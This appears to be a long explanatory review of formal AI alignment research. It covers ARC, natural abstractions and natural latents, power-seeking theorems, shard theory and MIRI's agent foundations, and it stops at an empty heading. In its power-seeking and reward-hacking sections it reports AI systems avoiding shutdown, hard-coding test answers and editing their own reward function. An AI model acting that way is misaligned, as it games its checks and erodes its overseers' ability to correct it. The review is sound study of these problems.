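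This is the same problem as the diamond and the cameras. Christiano still hopes to define the diamond as whatever normally causes the camera images, but he calls the idea far from a complete story. ARC made its agenda testable by starting with the parts it could state exactly, and it has postponed the question from 2021 until those parts work. Failure to explain small trained networks in the coming year would count heavily against the agenda, since everything later depends on explaining them. Success would show that the method works on learned structure, but the problem of a model that deceives its overseers would remain.

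## Natural abstractions: a broad hypothesis with one formal part

ARC's problem with the diamond would be easier if an AI's concept of a diamond were much the same as a person's. The alignment researcher John Wentworth expects this to hold for many ordinary concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of minds that learn about the same world will come to use roughly the same high-level concepts. He and David Lorell have turned one part of the hypothesis into theorems and left the rest informal.

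His standard example is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer who starts with even a tiny error soon loses track of all the velocities. But collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box. After a short time, those few numbers contain everything that helps to predict the gas. Wentworth (2025) points out in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that this is as true for a superintelligence or an alien as for a human, so all of them have a reason to think in terms of temperature.

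### Three claims in one hypothesis

The empirical claim is that different minds converge on the same concepts. Testing this requires examining their internal representations, because two systems can make identical predictions while representing the world differently.

The mathematical claim is that a definition can pick out the concepts that different minds will converge on. Wentworth's candidate definitions all involve redundancy. Any small patch of a turning gear is enough to work out how fast the whole gear turns, but not how a single atom elsewhere in the gear is jittering. On his account, natural abstractions consist of redundant information, like the gear's speed.

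The claim about human values is that the things people care about are among these shared concepts or can be built from them. This could be false even if the other two claims are true. An AI might have the human concepts of a tree and of temperature but no concept close to love or humour, which may depend on how human minds work.

Wentworth's plan for alignment needs all three. In *The Plan* (2023), he proposes to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's concepts reliably, look for a good goal among them, and write that goal into the part of the AI that searches for plans. The last step, which he calls retargeting the search, also requires the AI to have a general-purpose search process with a replaceable goal, which no theorem about concepts could guarantee.

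### Shared problems and true names

Wentworth describes this plan as the middle of a range of possible plans and is not strongly attached to it. He looks for problems that would hold up most plans in that range. Somebody trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not have known which design would work, but quick prototypes and a way to see the electric fields inside the material would have sped up work on any design. Wentworth thinks understanding abstraction is similarly useful. Interpretability researchers need it to know which structures in a network to treat as concepts, and theorists of embedded agency (agents that are part of the world they act on) need it to define what counts as a copy of a bacterium.

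This makes his work less dependent on any one plan, but it still depends on his judgement that abstraction is the bottleneck. He conceded in 2023 that outsiders had no clear way to check that judgement. He thought people would recognise this bottleneck only after repeatedly trying and failing to solve the problems of agent foundations.

His case for doing theory first resembles Kosoy's. He argues that engineers succeed mainly in fields with solid theoretical foundations, because trial and error is hopeless until a theory has cut down the number of things to try. Unlike Kosoy, he expects regular feedback from the physical world. For example, a correct definition of abstraction should pick out temperature for a gas and rotation speed for a gear.

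He hopes to find the "true name" of a concept, a mathematical definition that still captures the concept when somebody optimizes hard against it. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio, so they make sure the radio noise has zero correlation with the signal. If the signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the noise is its square, the correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper can tell from the noise whether the signal is 0. Mutual information, which measures everything that one variable reveals about another, is about 0.92 bits here. If the engineers get it down to zero, no analysis of the noise can reveal anything about the signal.

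A true name may be approximate. If a stated objective is within ε of what people want in every situation, the option that scores best on it is within 2ε of the option people would most want. An objective is dangerous when it fits well in familiar situations and badly elsewhere. Wentworth's example is the Soviet factory that had to maximize its number of nails and made useless thumbtacks.

Because he is searching for true names, he wants a very reliable formalism in the end but is ready to discard every draft along the way. He told critics in 2023 that researchers should add formality only when it is the right formality, and should otherwise stick to a sketch. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell which of the sketches he has proved.

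### The critique of 2023

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the agenda after checking their understanding with Wentworth. They separated its claims, wrote out full proofs of two theorems, and concluded that the theorems gave little direct support to the broad claims.

One of the two, the telephone theorem, concerns information that passes along a chain of variables, as in the children's game. It shows that any information that survives indefinitely must pass from each variable to the next almost perfectly. But the theorem describes what happens at infinite distance, and most useful concepts are more local, such as the speed of a gear, which matters mainly to things near it.

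The reviewers also objected that the theory counted information but did not account for how hard it is to use. A message scrambled with a function that nobody can feasibly invert still contains all the original information, but it is useless to a reader. Two minds could therefore share an abstraction according to the theory even if neither could translate the other's version.

Another objection was that redundancy depends on how one describes a system. For example, two particles might always be either both to the left of some point or both to the right. Each particle's position then reveals which side the other is on, so information about the side is redundant. If a physicist instead records their midpoint and the distance between them, only the midpoint reveals the side, and the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that physics is local, so there is a strongly preferred way to divide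 the world into parts. One reviewer remained doubtful because physicists use both descriptions.

Wentworth accepted most of the other points. He agreed that he had been overexcited when he called one of the central claims basically proven. He had also told the reviewers that his proof of another result was wrong, and that he now thought the result was probably false. The reviewers were most worried that nobody had run a major experiment almost two years after he announced a project to test the hypothesis. He answered that he had done small checks on networks that classify handwritten digits, but still lacked the details he needed to tell whether a larger experiment was measuring the right thing.

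### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell then developed a definition that works at finite distances and tolerates error, which answered one of the objections. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural over two observables *X*₁ and *X*₂ if it meets two conditions:

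Mediation: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂

Mediation means that the observables are independent once Λ is known. Redundancy means that either observable alone determines Λ. The approximate version of redundancy only requires the entropy H(Λ | *X*ᵢ), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one observable, to be small. The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions when the observables are two separate chunks of the gas.

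For example, suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Until she knows the bias, the first batch helps her predict the second, because if she gets 700 heads in the first, she can expect about 700 in the second. Once she knows the bias exactly, the first batch no longer helps, so the bias meets the mediation condition. It also roughly meets the redundancy condition, because she can estimate it from the share of heads in either batch with a standard error of at most √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.016.

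Not every redundant quantity is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell consider the median of a batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, knowing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. But the batches are not independent given the median, because batches with 600 and 900 heads have the same median and lead to very different predictions about the other batch.

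The main theorem is about translation. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has a latent that meets the mediation condition. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever such latent he has, if and only if hers is natural.

To prove this, first suppose each observable alone determines Alice's latent. That latent is then information the two observables share. Anything that makes them independent must include this information, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. For the converse, suppose Alice's latent is a function of every latent that makes the observables independent. Bob could use *X*₁ as his latent, because *X*₂ adds no information about *X*₁ once he knows *X*₁, so Alice's latent must be a function of *X*₁. He could equally use *X*₂, so Alice's latent must also be a function of *X*₂, which is the redundancy condition.

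In the coin example, Alice can rely on this even if Bob models the coin's shape and weight and never thinks about bias. As long as his model explains everything that connects the two batches, it determines which side has the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

The guarantee holds only where a natural latent exists, and for many pairs of observables none does. Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide the world into observables and on what to predict about them. An AI that predicts much better than people may not agree with them on predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell have proved that the theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy but not small disagreements about predictions. The objection about scrambled messages still applies, because a function from Bob's latent to Alice's may exist without anyone being able to compute it. The theorem also doesn't show that minds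 will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give only an intuitive reason to expect this, which is that a natural latent is the smallest summary that suffices and so suits any mind with limited capacity.

### Two bounties

A finite number of flips cannot determine a coin's exact bias, so the bias does not strictly satisfy the redundancy condition. It satisfies a looser condition, which Wentworth and Lorell call stochastic, in which either observable alone gives nearly as much information about the latent as both together. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes a stricter, deterministic condition, in which each observable nearly determines the latent. The stricter condition makes the theorems much simpler, but realistic models contain many quantities that, like the bias, satisfy only the looser one.

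In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of their conjecture that wherever a good stochastic natural latent exists, there is a deterministic one that is nearly as good. A proof would mean that the choice between the two doesn't matter much. In August they published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, closed the bounty, and wrote that they expected the result to be foundational for almost all their later work on the subject.

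*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* recounts how Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in the published proof after about 20 hours. They had been working through it as practice before trying for the bounty. With Lorell's help, they showed that the error in one step could grow without limit. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) acknowledges the mistake and proves a related result with a different measure of error. Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture. In long computer searches over small examples, they never found a case where the best deterministic latent had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

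Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, and a computer checked the proof in Lean. For every stochastic latent Λ there is a deterministic latent Γ such that

I(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | *X*₁) + H(Γ | *X*₂) ≤ *C* · [I(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; *X*₂ | *X*₁) + I(Λ; *X*₁ | *X*₂)]

where I is mutual information and *C* is the same for all distributions. Lorell's value for *C* was 1,771. Other people, also using AI models, soon reduced it to 96 and extended the theorem to any number of observables. One of them also found that *C* can't be lower than about 1.95.

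The size of *C* matters in practice. For Carol's coin, the bracket on the right is about 1 bit, because a second batch adds half a bit of information about the bias whichever batch comes first. The two batches share only about 3.9 bits of information, so a constant latent, which explains nothing, already has a total error of about 3.9 bits on the left. The theorem guarantees nothing useful about this coin until someone proves it with *C* below about 3.9.

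The second bounty was for a stronger conjecture. A redund is a variable for which each of two observables carries nearly all the available information. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that there is always a largest redund, which contains all the others and whose error is only a small constant times theirs. Grisha Pochuev refuted this with a counterexample in which *X*₁ is a string of *n* random bits and *X*₂ is a copy of it, except that with a small probability ε the whole copy is blank. Each bit is a redund with error ε. A largest redund would have to retain all *n* bits even when the copy is blank, so its error would grow with *n*. A bound that grows slightly faster than ε may still hold, since *X*₂ comes close to being a largest redund in this example.

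These exchanges show how much a precise conjecture helps outsiders. Chan, Lang and Jenner had to reconstruct the agenda's claims from dozens of informal posts before they could criticize them, whereas Harwood and Gillen worked from a published proof and needed 20 hours. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in the Shallow Review, estimates that the agenda has only one to ten full-time researchers, so a few outsiders checking proofs make a real difference.

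But precision can also lead researchers to work on whatever is easiest to state. One of the people who improved the 2026 theorem said the problem was a fun challenge but not especially important to the wider agenda. The machine-checked proof settles whether the conjecture is true, but Lorell considers it too ugly to write out in prose and wants a simpler one that people can learn from. Wentworth expects human understanding to remain the bottleneck even when AI does much of the research, partly because people have to tell real progress from plausible rubbish.

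### A foothold, and what comes next

In his 2025 update, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold and describes the search for the next one as "wide open". The theory may show which variables belong in a law about gases, for example, but it doesn't give the law that relates them. It also leaves open how a mind would represent those variables, one of the gaps Chan, Lang and Jenner had pointed out. Wentworth now hopes to approach the problem both by studying physical systems and by looking for regularities in how trained networks store what they learn.

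Several readers of the update thought he was generalizing from too few examples. One compared him to the Aristotelians, whom Francis Bacon criticized for basing universal theories on a handful of cases. This reader thought natural latents blurred basic distinctions in linguistics, such as that between a particular tree and the category of trees, and recommended studying many individual words before attempting a theory. Another doubted that there is a formula for good concepts any more than there is one for a strong economy.

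Wentworth's examples partly support this. A gas, a gear and a biased coin are all systems in which a few numbers summarize a great many similar parts. He also suggests that a general fact about abstraction may explain why nearly every technical diagram consists of boxes joined by lines. A reader's simpler explanation is that people draw only the diagrams they can follow. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would need too many arrows. If the reader is right, the pattern comes from the limits of human minds, and a more capable AI need not share it.

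The claim about values drew the most direct criticism. A reader argued that the way people's values change as they learn and reflect depends on how their minds work, so an AI with a different kind of mind would have no simple matching concept. Another reader thought that replacing a mind's goals would be about as hard as building a new mind, because values are spread throughout it. A third replied that people can easily work out what they would do if they had different goals, which suggests that planning and goals are somewhat separable. The theorems about latents don't bear on this dispute, and Wentworth's claim about temperature could still be true even if he is wrong about values.

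### Do neural networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell consider convergence the default and cite several kinds of evidence. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concept before they hear the word. Engineers can merge the weights of different language models and get one that works. And in 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks are coming to represent the world in the same way. The merging evidence is weaker than it looks, since engineers usually merge models trained from a common starting point. Chan, Lang and Jenner's review also lists results that count against convergence. In one experiment from 2023, networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different ways of solving an algebra problem.

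Ziyin and Chuang explain a 2025 proof of the strongest form of convergence so far, though for a very simple kind of network, the deep linear network. Its layers only multiply their inputs by weights. If two such networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, every layer of one ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, apart from a rotation. This holds even if the networks differ in size and learn from different data. The proof also suggests at least six ways the convergence can fail.

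For Wentworth's purposes, why the networks converge matters as much as whether they do. Most solutions that fit the data equally well lack this property, but the training method leads both networks to ones that have it. That would help explain why one neural network resembles another, but it gives no reason to expect either to resemble a brain. Wentworth's argument from the gas, by contrast, relies on the physics and not on how the observer learned.

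Critics dispute even the argument from physics. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis on grounds close to the view that abstractions depend on the observer. Others point out that deriving the laws of heat from the motion of molecules requires someone to choose how coarsely to describe the gas. Experiments on trained networks could narrow the disagreement, but finding similar representations in two networks would not be enough. Researchers would also have to check whether the shared parts satisfy mediation and redundancy, and whether networks fail to converge where no natural latent exists.

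## Power-seeking theorems and shard theory: one researcher's move away from proof

Alex Turner first proved theorems about why AI agents might seek power, then turned in 2022 to shard theory, an informal account of how values form. Comparing the two partly controls for differences between researchers, although Turner's collaborators changed, as did the AI systems that people most wanted to understand.

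### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had argued that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to survive and gather resources, a claim known as instrumental convergence. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to prove a version of it. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward.

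Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to a single end state, and the other lets it choose among three different end states. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches. Each of the four has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. If the agent cares mostly about the long run, its best action is the one that can reach the end state with the highest reward. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the second action is optimal with probability 3/4. If the single end state represents shutdown, three quarters of reward functions favour avoiding it.

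Realistic rewards are not drawn independently, and the 2021 version does not assume they are. Suppose the rewards are 10 for shutdown and 3, 2 and 1 for the other end states. There are 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four states, and only six give the 10 to shutdown. The other 18 favour keeping options open. Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting rearrangements in this way. Their proof applies when the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of those open after another. Swapping the matching states turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set. Whichever reward function one starts from, the rearrangements that favour the smaller set therefore never outnumber those that favour the larger.

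They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V*_R(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V*_R is the total reward that an optimal policy earns starting from *s*, γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and the average is over reward functions R. Subtracting R(*s*) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front converts the total to a reward per step. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that gives later rewards nearly full weight has power of *n*/(*n* + 1) when it can choose among *n* end states. That gives 1/2 for shutdown and 3/4 for the state with three options.

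The theorems are not true by definition, because the route to a state with more power can take longer. In a counterexample from the paper, one route leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The second route is still optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because it reaches two of the first route's three possible end states sooner.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

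Turner and colleagues cautioned that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorems assume an agent that sees its whole environment and acts optimally, which trained systems rarely do. Turner's team conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. In a post accompanying their paper, Turner added that the results don't show that power-seeking is hard to discourage.

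Because the claims were precise, people could find mistakes in them. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* withdrew one early claim after Turner noticed that it was partly tautological, since both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. The paper also suggested that optimal agents tend to avoid breaking a vase, since breaking it removes options. A reader objected that an optimal agent has no reason to spare the vase if the reward function ignores it. The theorem counts every way of assigning rewards to states, and most of these reward a room with a broken vase differently from the same room with an intact one, but reward functions that people write usually ignore most such details.

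Turner then generalized the theory, arguing in *Satisficers Tend To Seek Power* that the results depend on retargetability, not optimality. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing a setting, such as its reward function, redirects it towards different outcomes. A 2022 paper with Prasad Tadepalli covered agents that settle for a good enough result, agents that pick the best of a few random plans, and even agents that minimize their utility.

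When Turner announced that paper, he wrote that he had become "way more excited about shard theory", though he still found the theorems beautiful. He thought the first paper was seriously mistaken to treat reward as what a trained agent tries to maximize. His post on the theorems now opens with a warning that this misconception "can seriously damage your ability to understand how AI works". Turner no longer believed the bridge principle that connected the theorems to trained systems, although no experiment or counterexample had refuted the theorems themselves.

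### Thorstad's Dreamland

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects a different step in the argument from the theorems to catastrophe. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) raised five challenges, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) develops three against Turner's theorems. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs agents that want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. In the theorems, power is the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent has, which even an agent that wants to save the whales can seek.

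He also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine resting places and the rest of the world has three, the earlier calculation gives a probability of 9/12 that entering Dreamland is optimal. Designers would have an easy way to make real agents safe if those agents would enter Dreamland, but if they would see that all nine states are much like being shut down, counting states is little help in predicting whether they would avoid shutdown. The result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, much as redundancy in Wentworth's theory depends on the choice of variables.

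Thorstad's remaining challenge concerns the rearrangements. Suppose somebody values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the options means most rearrangements of these values favour a crime, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit one. Neither upbringing nor training assigns values at random.

Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of this in the paper. They noted that some rearrangements are likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though doing so might be hard. In an accompanying post, Turner argued by analogy that if typing random strings usually made a computer explode, nobody would feel safe typing a thesis on it until they understood why. The analogy is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely a carefully trained system is to seek power.

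Turner and Tadepalli speculated that different reward functions would train different internal goals into an agent, which would make trained agents retargetable. Thorstad replied that this goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument. In an online exchange, Elstner accepted that Turner's theorems are about selecting from an ensemble of possible agents, but pointed to work by Victoria Krakovna that extends them towards particular trained agents. Tarsney built a new formal framework in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) and concluded that the convergence claim contains "at least an element of truth" but may be of limited use for prediction.

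### Reward as a chisel

Pope, Turner and colleagues took human learning as their main evidence in *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of posts that began that July. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. This activates the brain's reward centre, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time these thoughts form a friendship "shard", an influence on decisions that only some situations activate. On this view, a trained AI system would also have many such influences rather than one overall goal.

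In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the most influential post in the series, Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, such as how to recognise trash and pick it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it won't necessarily want to press it, because doing so would train it to care about the button, and less trash would then end up in the can.

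Turner points out that the theorems guaranteeing that reinforcement learning arrives at the policy with the most reward assume the agent explores everything. A person who never tries cocaine does not come to crave it, however rewarding it would have been. He adds that selecting for something need not produce a creature that wants it, since evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that have it as their goal.

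The theory made two broad predictions: reinforcement learning would not produce systems whose main aim is the reward signal, and trained networks would have several goals that depend on context. But it had no criterion for how strong an influence must be to count as a shard, or for when two influences count as one. Somebody could describe inconsistent behaviour as a contest between shards and consistent behaviour as the work of one strong shard. Turner has warned alignment researchers about suggestive names, and another researcher has since proposed adding "shard" to the list of problem terms.

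Some writers tried to make shard theory more precise. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, tried to set out the theory's basic objects and how a schedule of rewards relates to the values a system learns. A footnote in Turner's essay on reward connects the claim that training builds on existing thoughts to the neural tangent kernel, which describes mathematically how a small training step changes a network's outputs. Neither gives a procedure for finding or counting the shards in a network.

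### The cheese and the corner

The main experiments used a network that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to steer a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always within a 5×5 area in the top-right corner, and the mouse learned to reach it almost every time. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

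Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside the network for the cause. They found eleven channels that track the location of the cheese. A channel is a grid of numbers, each corresponding to a part of the maze. The team's first post on the results, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes setting a single number in one of these channels to +5.5, after which the mouse often went to the matching place in the maze. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) later compared versions of this intervention. Changing only channel 55 worked least well, and changing all the cheese channels worked best. Control was always partial, and it was harder to send the mouse to places far from the path between its starting point and the top-right corner.

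The team also found a way to adjust the network's goals without locating any channels. They recorded its internal activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. When they subtracted the difference from the network's activity as it ran, the mouse ignored the cheese. Turner made a similar "top-right vector" that drew the mouse to the top-right corner when added, and showed that the two vectors could be combined.

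The researchers took some care to avoid hindsight. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (2023), the collection of Turner's posts on the project, includes a post of predictions before the results. But the mouse's habit of going to either the cheese or the corner was already known, so it did not test shard theory. The network's original trainers had called it goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but not new situations, and this explanation does not require shards.

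The team added the finding that cheese-seeking and corner-seeking can be adjusted separately. Shard theory gives a reason to expect this, so the result mildly supports it. But while the theory inspired the experiments, it did not specify which channels would matter or how strong their effects would be. A network with the single goal of reaching cheese would also need to track where the cheese was, so finding cheese channels doesn't distinguish shard theory from a single-goal account.

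Researchers kept using the method after interest in the original question faded. Turner and others soon used the same kind of addition and subtraction to steer the language model GPT-2, and activation steering is now its own field, which does not depend on shard theory. Another group has since extended the maze work to an agent with several objects to collect. They found that the network chose among targets by changing its activity at the targets' locations, rather than by using a separate channel for each one.

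### Did reward hacking refute the theory?

Critics objected that Turner's essay on reward analysed only a narrow class of training methods, in which the algorithm adjusts behaviour directly without building a model of the world. They argued that even these methods can produce a network that learns to plan, and that a planner that understands its situation may well aim at reward. Turner replied that he had restricted the analysis to those methods but that the lesson was broader. He thought the important factor was how much of a system's computation goes into an explicit search for reward. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared the theory with research on human learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences that may make learned values less local.

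A more basic dispute arose over reward hacking when language models began, for example, hard-coding the expected answers to tests. Many people thought this refuted the claim that AI systems don't aim at reward. Turner at first partly agreed, and drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed. He then remembered that his essay was about systems that pursue the reward signal itself, not systems that find unintended ways to earn it.

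In a later review of his claims, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude, step by step, into editing its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The result supports his prediction about tampering, but he acknowledges that researchers have no experimental data on other ways of pursuing reward for its own sake, and that different motives can produce the same behaviour.

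Turner's 2022 essay already discusses the reward signal itself, so he did not invent the distinction to escape the evidence. But a claim is hard to test if even its author is unsure whether a well-known finding contradicts it. He has since published two predictions and said what would disprove each. The first fails if somebody shows that a system trained with standard reinforcement learning tries to influence its reward signal and, when it must choose between the reward and finishing the task, chooses the reward more than 70% of the time. The second fails only if there is also evidence that the system did not learn this behaviour from text about misbehaving AI.

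He has also withdrawn his 2022 argument that an AI system would learn other goals before it had any idea of reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers direct reward-seeking more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. Neither prediction refers to shards, and both could hold for a system with a single goal other than reward, so they test the claim about reward much better than the claim about many context-dependent values.

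### Easier to join, harder to refute

Newcomers took up shard theory quickly. Udell, a member of "Team Shard" in a mentorship programme, wrote an overview four weeks after the series began and soon co-authored the first maze results. Contributing to the theorems was harder. Logan Smith, for example, wrote code to calculate power in toy environments, which saved Turner from working out many integrals by hand.

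Critics, however, found shard theory harder to test than the power-seeking theorems. Thorstad had no part in the work on power-seeking, but he could apply Turner's theorem to Dreamland and show what followed. Nobody could do the same with shard theory, because it has no definition from which to derive an unwelcome result. People arguing about it tended to end up arguing about what it claimed. The clearest tests came from the parts that Turner later restated in terms of observable choices.

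Most of the attention to the theorems now comes from philosophers such as Thorstad and Tarsney. Turner works on the Scalable Alignment team at Google DeepMind. In 2024 he wrote that he was no longer so pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment. He still uses the word "shards" to explain how reinforcement learning might produce a system that seeks reward.

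## MIRI's agent foundations: from listed formal problems to general clarification

Turner changed direction once, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has done so several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Its most formal period began in 2013, and at the end of 2014 it published a list of open problems.

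### Fourteen problems

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, named 14 technical problems under six topics.

| Topic | Named problems | A question they raise |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world models | Naturalized induction, ontology identification | How should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent? |
| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals, logical counterfactuals | What would have happened if a deterministic program had chosen differently? |
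| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities, logical priors | How likely is a mathematical claim that nobody has proved or refuted? |
| Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection, Löbian obstacle | How can an agent trust a successor smarter than itself? |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility, utility indifference, domesticity | How can designers build an agent that doesn't resist correction? |
| Value learning | Multi-level world models, ambiguity identification, operator modeling | How can an agent learn what its operators want? |

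Soares and Fallenstein defended starting with theory by pointing to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers who understand it know what their shortcuts are supposed to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal for general intelligence, because they thought a solution nobody could run would still help engineers judge solutions they could run.

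Most of the 14 problems are about finding the right definitions, so MIRI had not committed to one formalism as Kosoy later did. It was committed to the claim that good definitions exist and that people should find them before anyone builds a superintelligent system. The agenda briefly considers whether the work might prove irrelevant. It says that all work done in advance carries this risk, but doesn't describe any result that would show the work to be irrelevant.

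### Knowing the machine but not the output

Soares and Fallenstein explain logical uncertainty with a box that holds a Rube Goldberg machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. An observer may be unsure which chute because she doesn't know which machine is in the box, and ordinary probability theory can handle that. But she may know every part of the machine and still be unsure, because working out what it does would take too long.

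Probability theory can't represent this second kind of doubt. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows why with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement can't be less probable than one that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated it.

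Any agent with limited computing power faces this kind of doubt when it predicts the consequences of a plan or the behavior of a program. The hardest case is an AI system that designs a more capable successor. If the system could predict everything the successor would do, the successor would not be smarter. Soares and Fallenstein argued that designers can't be confident in how a system reasons under this kind of doubt until they know what good reasoning under it would be.

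The problem was precise enough that proposed solutions could be shown to fail. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a method with attractive properties for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no computer could even approximate its probabilities.

### Beliefs as market prices

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a partial solution called logical induction. They treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Every statement in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if true and nothing if false. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell its share for 50 cents. A slow theorem prover publishes new proofs each day.

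A trader is a program that chooses what to buy and sell on day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. It exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings over time have a lower bound but no upper bound. A value is possible if the proofs published so far haven't ruled it out. A logical inductor is a computable reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

Suppose the reasoner always prices a share that pays $1 if the *n*th digit of π is a 7 at 20 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells one share for each digit gains about 10 cents a share on average. The trader's profit would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep making this mistake. If no efficient program can predict the digits better than this one-in-ten frequency does, the inductor's price has to approach 10 cents.

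The same argument applies to other patterns that an efficient trader could use. For example, suppose a program can quickly generate an endless list of programs that all eventually stop. By day *n*, a logical inductor becomes nearly certain that the *n*th program stops, even if running it would take far longer than *n* days, so it can reach the right answer before the theorem prover does.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. For any single trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. Their algorithm combines a growing number of traders, each with a limited budget, into one large trader. It then sets each day's prices so that the large trader can make only a negligible profit.

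"Logical Induction" lists 12 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner. Logical inductors are designed to have only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the paper proves that formal versions of the other ten follow. For instance, the reasoner's beliefs are logically consistent in the limit.

Logical inductors also cope with a probabilistic version of the liar paradox, in which a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 80 cents. If the price is lower, traders buy shares in the sentence because each will pay $1, and if it is higher, they sell because the shares will be worthless. As *n* increases, the sentence's price on day *n* approaches 80 cents. This mattered to MIRI because it had worried in its 2014 agenda that paradoxes of self-reference would stop an agent from trusting reasoning like its own.

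### No promise about any particular day

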